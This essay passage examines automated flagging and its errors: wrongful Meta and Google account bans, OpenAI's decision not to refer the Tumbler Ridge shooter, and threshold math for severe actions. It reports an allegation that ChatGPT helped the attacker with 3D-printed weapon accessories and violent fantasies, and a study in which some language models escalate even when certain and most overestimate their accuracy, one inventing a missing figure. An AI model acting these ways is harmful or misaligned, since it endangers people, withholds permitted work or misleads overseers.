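For minor violations, a platform may delete the post and give the user a strike, then close the account after several strikes. But users accused of child exploitation say they lost their accounts without warning. Platforms often close linked accounts too, so someone flagged on Instagram can also lose their Facebook account.

American companies that become aware of suspected child abuse images, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. NCMEC adds analysis and passes the report to the police in the relevant country. In 2025 it received 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million files, and 77% of the reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States.

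NCMEC says it referred more than 18.8 million reports to the police and classed more than 4.5 million as "informational". These figures add up to more than the total, perhaps because one report can go to several agencies. An informational report may lack details such as a location, or it may concern a widely circulated image that many people have already reported, so it isn't necessarily false. Some reports don't identify a suspect. Amazon's AI division alone sent 1.1 million reports about possible abuse images in AI training data, with no usable information about an offender or a victim.

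A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report, but it loses very little by sending a needless report. The police do most of the sorting of these reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, described the effect to a New Mexico jury in a case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). Meta had repeatedly reported viral images and memes. It had also reported hacked accounts with only the original owner's details, which led investigators to the wrong person. In 2023 McNulty wrote to Meta that its reports lacked credibility with the police.

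According to McNulty, about two-thirds of the specialised American police units refused Meta's tips at the time because of their poor quality. Whole organisations had alert fatigue, so any tips about real abusers went unread along with those about memes. She said the reports had improved over the last two years or so.

Even a perfect match can lead to a wrongful action if the account was hacked. The software may correctly identify a file as showing abuse, but the account's owner may never have seen it. PhotoDNA's error rate of one in 50 billion covers only mistakes in matching files, so it doesn't measure how often the wrong person is blamed.

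European police also struggle with the volume. Sweden ran a national operation in 2023 to deal with reports from as far back as 2018 that it hadn't prioritised, according to the European Commission. In Denmark, police opened fewer cases in 2024 than in 2022 (2,097, down from 2,474), even though reports rose from 7,556 to 10,918. The lack of a case doesn't prove a user innocent, since several reports can concern one user and some describe acts that aren't crimes under national law.

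### A father's photographs

The best-known false report of this kind concerned a San Francisco father whom The New York Times identified only as Mark in 2022. In February 2021, his young son had a painful swelling of the genitals, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark's phone automatically copied them to his Google account, which Google closed two days later. The photographs were new, so they could not have been on any list of known files.

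Mark lost his email, contacts and family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. He explained the medical reason in an appeal, which Google rejected. Google had also reported him. The San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account.

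Google's reviewers had little more than the image the classifier had flagged, so they could easily repeat its error. The police could look at the circumstances, and they cleared the account holder, but nothing in the process required Google to reconsider after that. Closing his account had also cut off the channels he could have used to answer the police sooner.

### Meta's account closures

By August 2025, tens of thousands of people had complained that Meta had banned their Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, according to BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Many said it had wrongly accused them of child sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledged in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied any wider problem. It often restored individual accounts after the BBC asked about them.

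One of these users, a former teacher in London whom the BBC called Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. In June a human moderator reportedly checked the case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got Facebook back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram, and he feared a visit from the police.

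Users often have to guess why they were banned. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* describes a great-grandmother in Massachusetts who thought the cause was a photograph of herself with her first great-grandchild, and a restaurant owner who thought it was a video of her staff captioned "love these kids". Meta hadn't told either of them the reason. Reporters couldn't see the evidence behind most of these bans, so some of the complaints may be unfounded. The cases in which Meta apologised are stronger evidence of wrongful bans.

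Meta's denial of a wider problem can be compatible with tens of thousands of wrongful bans. The Wire's *Meta says it removed 160000 advertiser accounts in India* (2026) reports that Meta said it removed 4 million accounts worldwide in 2025 as part of its action against child exploitation. If 99% of those removals were correct, 40,000 people would have lost their accounts wrongly.

A petition against Meta's bans, which also covers other accusations, had 36,000 signatures when the BBC reported on it and more than 60,000 by March 2026. That month, Boston 25 News' *Back in Business* reported that the Massachusetts attorney general's office had confirmed a rise in complaints from locked-out users. The office was sending them recovery tips from Meta and warning them that it couldn't recover their accounts itself. The tips told people who couldn't log in to use the procedure for hacked accounts.

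In Maryland, Meta told a high-school student accused of exploiting a minor that she could not request another review. After a local television station intervened, Meta restored another girl's account, which was mostly about her dogs, and said "We got this wrong," according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. Meta tells users that it reports child exploitation to NCMEC. Users who get their accounts back can't tell from that whether any such report has been withdrawn.

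In March 2026, Meta said that AI would make more of the decisions about which accounts break its rules and handle more of the appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Months later, it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. An AI that reviews another AI's decisions on appeal may make the same mistakes.

A Meta spokesman said that older tools had banned the five accounts The New York Times had asked about, and that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If the claim is right, the new tools reduce both kinds of error, though Meta didn't say what it counted as a mistake. In the running example, 13% fewer false positives would leave about 8,700 wrongly flagged accounts instead of 9,990. If the 13% is a rate per decision, AI that makes 15% more decisions than the staff did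 will make about as many mistakes.

Fewer mistakes also wouldn't have helped Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. After hackers seized her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but according to Constantin, nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

### What the error figures count

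Five companies gave the European Commission figures on their scanning for child abuse in the EU. Their error rates for 2024 are not directly comparable because the companies calculated them differently.

| Company | Error rate | Errors counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | 10 files that reviewers rejected | 1,834 files flagged by matching |
| Meta | 0.12% | about 1,800 files restored after appeal | about 1.5 million files acted on |
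| Yubo | 13% | cases in which moderators took no action | cases automatically flagged as grooming |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0 account actions reversed | 0 appeals |
| Microsoft | none given | – | – |

Google's figure is the share of alerts that its reviewers found to be wrong, which implies a PPV of 99.5%. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, calculates its figure in much the same way, but its software has a harder task. It looks for new images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Whether a message is grooming can depend on who wrote it and what was said before it. Both calculations assume that the reviewers are right, but Ryan's case shows that a reviewer can confirm a mistaken alert.

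Meta counts a removal as an error only if a user appealed and won. Users appealed the removal of about 76,900 files, or 5% of the total, and won 2.3% of those appeals, which gives about 1,800 errors. This method treats the other 95% of removals as correct. If 2.3% of those were also wrong, Meta would have wrongly removed about 35,000 files in total. The true number is probably lower, since innocent users have more reason to appeal, but it is above 1,800 if any innocent user gave up or lost their appeal.

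Google's error rate fell from 1.14% in 2023 to 0.54% in 2024, but the share of users who won an appeal against a suspension rose from 3% (10 of 297) to 9% (19 of 216). The two figures measure different things, because the error rate covers only files flagged by matching, while a user may have been suspended for another reason, or because a hacker uploaded a file that really was illegal.

LinkedIn's 0% error rate comes from dividing zero by zero. The company also listed one user complaint for the year. It processed 24 million images and videos and found a single abuse image, which is too few cases for any error rate to mean much.

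### Why companies scan anyway

No staff could do this work without software. Looking at each of Microsoft's 9.6 billion items for five seconds would take about 7,400 people working full time, and strangers would see everyone's private files. Automatic matching exposes far fewer innocent people's pictures to human reviewers than any manual search would.

The harm from missed cases is also severe. In 2025 NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports that it considered urgent or that involved a child in imminent danger. Even a known image can lead the police to someone who is abusing a child now, and each new copy harms the victim again. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years.

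The EU's temporary law allowing companies to voluntarily scan private messages expired on 3 April 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. During an earlier legal gap that began in December 2020, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%. There is no reason to think that abuse fell by the same amount, so many real cases must have gone unreported. We can't tell from this figure how many of the missing reports were useful.

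The Commission concluded that the scanning contributes significantly to protecting children and that nothing indicates it is disproportionate, but admitted that the available data are too poor for a definitive answer. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a long-standing opponent of the scanning, calls it reckless to make the law permanent on such evidence and points to significant error rates. He is right about the data, but his argument about error rates is much stronger against software that judges conversations than against file matching, which accounts for Google's half a per cent.

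### How a chat service decides to call the police

People tell chatbots about plans, fears and violent fantasies that they might not post in public. US law requires companies to report child exploitation but not threats of violence, so OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote its own rule for when to contact the police. Its software flags an account, and people then decide whether the user broke its usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. In 2025 a referral required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

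Judging whether a violent conversation points to a real attack is harder than judging whether a file shows abuse. A reviewer can look at an illegal image, but a planned attack hasn't happened yet, and the user may be a novelist, a teenager showing off, someone with intrusive thoughts or someone planning an attack. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress of needless police involvement.

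On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured around two dozen other people, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, after she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some urged the company to call them. Its leaders decided the case didn't meet the threshold for calling them, and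 OpenAI closed the account without telling the police.

Closing Van Rootselaar's account did little to prevent an attack. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that she had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. When OpenAI bans a novelist by mistake, the novelist loses their work, even though a ban doesn't stop a determined attacker from signing up again.

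The police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, Israel National News reports. Nobody had both this history and the conversations, which OpenAI held. This is the best argument that OpenAI should have made the referral, even if the conversations looked inconclusive on their own. A referral might still not have stopped her, since the police had already intervened more than once.

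### How the rule changed

O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, she dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria before the attack. But it apparently didn't apply the revised criteria to accounts it had already banned. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News had asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and had received no answer to similar questions the day before.

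OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its software. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, complained that he hadn't seen a detailed plan for these changes, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

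Some accusations go beyond the missing referral. A media report summarised by Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies. If that is true, a refusal by ChatGPT would have been a safeguard that produced no false police reports.

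### What one miss does to the threshold

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the tighter rules to flag more people wrongly. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he cites parents caught by automatic reporting of child abuse images and innocent people stuck on no-fly lists.

In an invented example, a chat service has 100 million users, and 100 of them will discuss a real plan for an attack this year, a base rate of one in a million. The software flags 90 of these would-be attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 30% of the flagged attackers and 0.1% of the other flagged users. After the company misses an attacker, with terrible results, it loosens the rule, and reviewers refer 70% of the flagged attackers and 2% of the other flagged users.

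| Referral rule | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Attackers not reported | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 27 | 100 | 73 | 21% |
| Looser | 63 | 2,000 | 37 | 3% |

The looser rule leads to reports on 36 more attackers and 1,900 more people who weren't going to attack anyone, or about 53 for each additional attacker. If police contact prevents one attack in four, that means nine more attacks prevented, with about 211 additional false reports for each. Many people would accept this if a false report meant a quiet conversation at the door, but they might not if it meant a raid, especially since the people reported may include many in a mental health crisis.

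Under the strict rule, about 100,000 flagged users go unreported, and 63 of them are attackers, or roughly one in 1,600. People who read an attacker's conversations after the attack know how they ended, but the reviewers had to judge them among all the others without knowing that. Van Rootselaar's account was evidently not an average flag, because a dozen employees discussed it, so the chance that she would attack was probably much higher than one in 1,600. Outsiders can't tell how much higher without seeing the conversations of users who wrote similar things and harmed nobody.

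The company is mostly under pressure to report users. If it misses a warning and people are killed, their families can sue and ministers can summon its executives. A user who gets a needless police visit may never learn that a chatbot company caused it. A successful referral is also hard to tell from a mistaken one, because in both cases the person reported attacks nobody.

The police can limit the harm by checking their own records before they visit anyone. Suppose that 20% of the attackers have a history like Van Rootselaar's, with earlier police visits and removed firearms, compared with 0.1% of the other people reported. Among the 2,063 reports under the looser rule, the police would find such a history for about 13 attackers and two other people, a PPV of 86%. That would justify an urgent visit to those 15. The police would still have to decide what to do about the roughly 2,000 people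 with no such history, about 50 of whom would be attackers.

The new rule can also apply to old flags. Canada's government asked OpenAI to review cases it had flagged earlier and make sure it reports them properly to the police, according to CityNews. In the invented example, applying the looser rule to the previous year's flags would produce 1,936 additional reports at once, 1,900 of them about people who had planned no attack.

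## How certain should a system be before each kind of action?

A company should be surer before it reports a user to the police than before it ends a chat, because a needless police visit does more harm than a needlessly ended chat. The certainty each action requires depends on how much harm it does when mistaken and how much good it does when correct. The American physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced this calculation to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, and it also applies to decisions about user accounts.

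### The action threshold

Let B be the good that an action does when the account is bad, compared with doing nothing, and C the harm it does when the account is good. If the account has a probability p of being bad, the expected benefit of acting is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. The two are equal at the action threshold:

p* = C / (C + B)

Above p*, acting does more good than harm. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so any unit works. The table applies invented weights to the 10,890 alerts in the running example, of which 900 are correct.

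| Action | B | C | Threshold | Benefit minus harm if the company acts on every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to confirm a payment | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 9,000 − 999 = +8,001 |
| Hold one payment for a day | 10 | 1 | 9% | 9,000 − 9,990 = −990 |
| Close the account and lodge a fraud marker | 10 | 100 | 91% | 9,000 − 999,000 = −990,000 |

With a PPV of 8.3%, the alert justifies only a text message, the mildest of the three actions. The PPV is just below the threshold for holding the payment and far below the threshold for closing the account. The table gives all three actions the same benefit, although closing an account probably stops more fraud than a text message. But even if closure did ten times as much good, its threshold would be 50%.

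The PPV is an average over all alerts, but the threshold applies to each alert. At the stricter detector setting described earlier, the company flags 600 bad accounts and about 500 good ones, and holding their payments gives a surplus of about 5,500. The looser setting adds weaker alerts on 300 bad accounts and about 9,490 good ones, so 3% of the added accounts are bad. The company should hold payments on the strong alerts and only send messages about the weak ones.

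Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. Software often uses a fixed cut-off of 50% instead, which is right only if a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) replaces that cut-off for security alerts with one based on how bad each error is.

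When an alert predicts an event instead of detecting something that already exists, B depends on how often the action prevents the event. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. For a drug twice as effective, the threshold is 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive the same threshold, which is the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. They warn that analysts who treat the future event as the disease itself count it twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit.

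The rule also applies to police referrals. Suppose an attack does 1,000 units of harm, a police visit does 1, a raid does 50, and either a visit or a raid prevents one attack in four. A visit is then justified if the risk of an attack is at least 1 / (0.25 × 1,000), or 0.4%, and a raid if the risk is at least 20%. In the invented chat service, the looser referral rule had a PPV of 3%, which is enough for visits but not for raids. For the extra reports that the looser rule added, the PPV was only 1.9% (36 attackers among 1,936 people).

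### How strong the further evidence must be

To get from the alert to a severe action, the company needs more evidence. The required likelihood ratio is the odds at the threshold divided by the odds after the alert. The threshold of 91% is odds of 10 to 1, and the alert leaves odds of 900 to 9,990:

10 / (900 / 9,990) = 111

The new evidence must therefore be 111 times as likely to appear for a bad account as for a good one. A check that confirms 90% of the flagged bad accounts must wrongly confirm no more than about 0.8% of the flagged good ones. Justifying a hold on a payment requires a ratio of only 1.11.

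Few single checks are that strong. The detector has a likelihood ratio of 90, so even a fully independent second detector of the same quality would raise the probability to only 89%. The careful clerk's ratio of 18 brings it to 62%. Two careful clerks who judge independently have a combined ratio of 324, which brings it to 97%. A clerk who mostly agrees with the software has a ratio of 1.8, so that clerk's approval could never justify closing an account, even if the company carefully records it.

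### Net benefit

The action threshold tells a company whether to act on one case. To judge a whole detector or review process, Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × p / (1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of cases checked, and p is the action threshold. The weight p / (1 − p) equals C / B, which is the number of correct actions that one wrongful action cancels out. Vickers and colleagues compare this weight to the exchange rate a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

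At a threshold of 1%, the net benefit in the running example is 0.000900 − 0.009990 × 1/99 = 0.000799. Acting on every alert is then as good as acting on 799 bad accounts per million and no good ones. At a threshold of 50%, the weight on false positives is 1 and the net benefit is 0.000900 − 0.009990 = −0.009090. Acting on every alert is then worse than doing nothing, by the equivalent of 9,090 correct actions per million accounts. Net benefit is negative whenever the threshold is above the PPV.

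A detector also has to do better than acting on everyone or acting on no one. Vickers and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 10% of men with a raised prostate test have an aggressive cancer. A further test finds 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. One doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, a threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. For this doctor, the further test has a net benefit of 3 per 100 men, and a biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of zero. For a second doctor, with a threshold of 2%, the net benefit is 3.8 for the test and 8.2 for a biopsy for everyone. The second doctor would therefore do better to biopsy every man than to rely on the test, even though its error rates are the same for both doctors.

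Acting on everyone can be clearly worse than acting on a model's predictions. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* describes a model that predicts a complication of aneurysm repair. At a threshold of 20%, the model had a net benefit of 5.9 to 6.7 per 100 patients, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone.

Net benefit also shows when review is worth paying for. The next table gives it per million accounts.

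| Who must confirm an alert | Threshold 1% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 799 | −9,090 | −99,000 |
| One careful clerk | 805 | 310 | −4,185 |
| Two careful clerks, independently | 729 | 704 | 479 |

These figures ignore the clerks' time. Vickers and colleagues would account for it by asking how many cases the company would put through a perfect test to find one true case. If the answer is 100, each review subtracts a hundredth of a correct action from the score, and reviewing 10,890 alerts subtracts 109. One clerk's score at the 1% threshold then drops from 805 to 696, so the company should send the text messages without review. At the 91% threshold, using two clerks still scores well above doing nothing, even after subtracting another 13 for the second clerk's time.

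### Different actions, different thresholds

An escalation rule can set a separate threshold for each action. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) describes two Google systems that make opposite trade-offs. Gmail let 0.1% of spam into inboxes to keep the share of good emails in the spam folder down to 0.05%, because users would rather delete some spam than miss an important message. For account recovery, Google would rather turn away some real owners than let in a hacker.

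Separate thresholds take more work, because someone has to test each one and revisit it whenever the action changes. True cases that fall between two thresholds also get only the milder action. For example, OpenAI judged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account bad enough to ban but not to report. The severity levels that Sidhu and colleagues recommend for routing alerts don't solve this on their own, because severity affects B but doesn't indicate whether the alert is right.

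A system can also use two thresholds for the same action and gather more evidence when the probability falls between them. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two such thresholds for medical treatment. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test in between. Suppose the company is deciding whether to hold a payment, with B = 10 and C = 1, and each review by the careful clerk costs 0.05. It should ignore accounts below about 1%, hold payments above 46% without review, and have the clerk check everything in between, including the 8.3% alert.

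A limited staff may not be able to check that many accounts, so *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses both thresholds to keep the expected number of reviews within a fixed limit. A company with too few clerks therefore gets a narrower middle zone, and the software decides more cases alone. The paper also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which makes the middle zone look better than it would be with real clerks.

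The clerk's check is most useful when it relies on evidence the detector never used, such as a payslip, because the clerk is then less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes. This evidence takes longer to get and often requires asking the customer for private documents. The clerk will also wrongly dismiss some true cases.

### Reversible steps and time limits

A minor, reversible first step, such as a text message about a card payment, has a low threshold because its C is low. But the message warns a guilty person and gives them time to move the money. It can also become a nuisance if an honest customer gets one every week.

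The longer a freeze lasts, the more harm it does to an honest customer, and the more certain the system should be before imposing it. If the harm is 1 unit a day and B stays at 10, the threshold is 9% for a one-day freeze, 50% for a ten-day freeze, and 91% for a hundred-day freeze. A bank that freezes accounts "temporarily" and then leaves them in a queue for three months has taken a severe action on evidence that was barely enough for a short freeze.

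A freeze that expires unless someone renews it prevents this. When no one reviews an alert, the default action should be whatever the evidence already justifies. In the earlier example of an understaffed company, clerks left 6,090 alerts unreviewed, about 500 of them correct. If every freeze on those accounts expires, about 500 bad customers get their accounts back, and any who know the time limit can wait for it to pass. If the freezes become permanent closures with C = 100, the harm to the 5,590 good customers is about 110 times the benefit. For a step with C = 0.1, the benefit is about nine times the harm, so the company should take that step even if no clerk responds.

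### Caps and cancellations

All these thresholds assume that the detector's error rates are known and stable. A daily cap on actions limits the harm from errors that nobody thought to include in the calculation. Suppose a faulty update raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%. The detector now flags 99,900 good accounts in a million, and the PPV falls to 0.9%. If the software can freeze only 100 accounts a day and someone fixes the fault after three days, the freezes affect at most 300 customers.

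During a real wave of fraud, though, the same cap would let most of the thieves through. The software should call a person when it reaches the cap, and that person should be allowed to raise the cap after looking at a sample of the new alerts. The company also has to make sure the cap doesn't become a daily target.

A cancellation lowers the probability each recipient assigns to the threat being real, but only if they know about it. At Kenwood, the message that brought the police came from someone who hadn't noticed the cancellation. To make sure every recipient knows, the system has to record who got the alert, including anyone it was forwarded to, and block any further action until they have seen the new status. Mistaken cancellations will then reach everyone too. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of real threats, every recipient will stop responding to those threats, so someone with new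 evidence must be able to reopen the alert.

### When the software decides whether to ask a person

Some AI systems choose whether to act or hand a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on this choice in *Act or Escalate?*, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film ratings. Each model made a prediction, then decided whether to act on it or escalate. Here "escalate" means handing the case to a person, which is usually the cautious option. If a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

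The researchers told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each case, and estimated the accuracy at which each model asked for help half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the closely related GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning they would usually ask for help even when certain to be right. A company that replaces one model with another can therefore change its threshold for action without knowing it.

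Telling a model how bad each outcome would be didn't always help. With that information, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the right choice 64% of the time, up from 62% without it. It reached 79% when it could also reason at length before choosing. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it was right almost every time, even on film ratings, which the training had left out. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, it made one up and was right only about 84% of the time.

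Newer models may choose better, but they still need an accurate probability. Most of the models tested overestimated their own accuracy in most conditions. A model that overestimates by 15 percentage points will act when its true accuracy is 60%, although it should wait for 75%. Its errors then carry an average penalty of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 per case, compared with 1 for asking a person.

### When a low probability is enough

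The strongest objection to demanding more certainty before a severe action is that a school with a possible gunman inside can't wait until it is 91% sure, and a doctor can't wait for proof while a patient is dying. The formula partly supports this objection, because a large B lowers the threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. The threshold can also change for one disease. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill.

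Suppose that an armed stop of innocent students does 100 units of harm, including the small risk that an officer shoots someone, and that stopping a real gunman does 10,000 units of good. Sending armed police then does more good than harm if the chance of a real gunman is above about 1%. If 10 of 1,000 alerts involve a real gunman, sending armed police to all 1,000 does 100,000 units of good and 99,000 units of harm. The objection is right that this is slightly better than doing nothing, by 1,000 units.

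Suppose the school instead has someone look at the video first. The delay loses 5% of the benefit, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 5% of the real guns and passes on 1% of the false alerts. The police now stop 9.5 gunmen on average, for a benefit of about 90,250, and the harm from mistaken stops falls to 990.

| Response to 1,000 gun alerts | Benefit | Harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
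| Send armed police at once | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Look at the video first | 90,250 | 990 | 89,260 |

The review loses almost a tenth of the benefit but avoids 99% of the harm. Sending armed police without looking is better than a quick review only if the probability is above about 9%. The threshold was 1% when the alternative was doing nothing. A caller who reports hearing shots could easily push the probability past 9%. The police could also set off while someone checks the video and turn back if it shows a bag of crisps, which would recover most of the time lost to the review.

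The same reasoning applies to a sepsis alert. Suppose needless antibiotics do 1 unit of harm, while prompt antibiotics bring 20 units of benefit to a stable patient with sepsis and 100 to one in shock. Immediate treatment is then justified when the probability of sepsis exceeds about 5% for the stable patient and 1% for the patient in shock. In the study by Wong and colleagues, only 2% to 4% of high scores came within the four hours before sepsis began, so a high score alone would justify immediate antibiotics for the patient in shock but not for the stable one. The doctor can see the shock without the software, and shock also makes sepsis more likely. For the stable patient, a blood test and another examination within the hour preserve most of the benefit at little risk.

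OpenAI is adding some milder actions of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), it announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give every user less detailed answers about past mass attacks. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would also be more careful with information that could be misused. Less detailed answers inconvenience a historian, but that harm is small enough to justify acting even when the probability of violence is very low. These limits can't replace a police referral for someone who already has a gun and a plan.

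### Whose harm and whose benefit?

A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic could at least have benefited from it, but when a bank freezes an honest customer's account, the customer bears the harm and other people get the benefit. We have no common scale for deciding how many prevented thefts make up for one family being unable to pay its rent. Even within medicine, *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the weighing of profit and loss as typically subjective and varying from patient to patient.

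This is a serious objection to treating B and C as measurements, but the trade-off remains, because every rule that acts on uncertain alerts implies a ratio between B and C. A company that closes accounts at a PPV of 8.3% acts as if one correct closure justified eleven wrongful ones. In its first rollout, HMRC suspended child benefit with a PPV of 39%, which makes sense only if a wrongful suspension does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. HMRC may believe that, but stating the ratio lets the families who lost their payments dispute it.

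People can also agree on some actions without agreeing on the ratio. The kidney-allocation study *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports results for seven cost ratios, which correspond to thresholds between 10% and 91%. For account closures, suppose the most lenient reasonable person thinks a wrongful closure does half as much harm as a correct one does good, and the strictest thinks it does ten times as much. Their thresholds are 33% and 91%. Both would reject closing accounts on the alert alone, at 8.3%, and both would accept it after two independent reviews, at 97%. They disagree only about cases between their thresholds, such as the 62% that one careful clerk can reach.

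*Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a similar proposal for medical guidelines, which would leave the middle zone to patients' preferences. That won't work for fraud, because flagged customers would decline a freeze that victims would want. Someone else has to set the threshold, and a bank would set it according to its own costs. If a missed fraud costs the bank £2,400 in refunds and a wrongful freeze costs it £25 in complaint handling, it saves money by freezing accounts whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1%. If it also had to pay each wrongly frozen customer £500, that threshold would rise to 18%, and the bank would no longer freeze accounts on an alert with an 8.3% chance of being correct.

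Compensation can't undo a night in a cell, and some people will object that no number of prevented thefts justifies ruining an innocent person. The formula would allow that if B were large enough. A legislature can prevent this by setting a minimum probability that applies whatever the benefit, much as EU law requires reasonable suspicion before officials pass on a passenger's name. If the minimum for freezing an account were 50%, the company in the running example would need the careful clerk's review for every freeze and would miss 90 of the 900 bad accounts it had flagged, a drawback that supporters of the minimum should acknowledge.

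For chat services, companies still set the threshold. The American broadcaster NPR reports that lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Kevin Leyton-Brown, the computer scientist who warned of wrongful flags, told CityNews that society has a right to regulate such decisions rather than leave them to private companies. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that companies should be open about how they decide, rather than be required to report more users. Openness would help under either approach. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little more than two a day, but Bot Mutiny notes that it gave no breakdown. If 20 of 200 people referred had a real plan, the PPV would be 10%, and if 100 did, it would be 50%.

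## How can wrongful actions be found and undone?

OpenAI may not know how many of its 200-odd police referrals were mistaken. An organisation rarely learns what a person would have done if it had left them alone, and it hears from only some of the people it wrongs, so it has to look for its mistakes.

### Evidence that the action destroys

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a microlending company he advised as a student. The company had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. If an AI system would have refused one of those loans, D'Amour could easily check whether the borrower had repaid it. But if the AI would have approved someone the officers had turned down, there was no repayment record to check.

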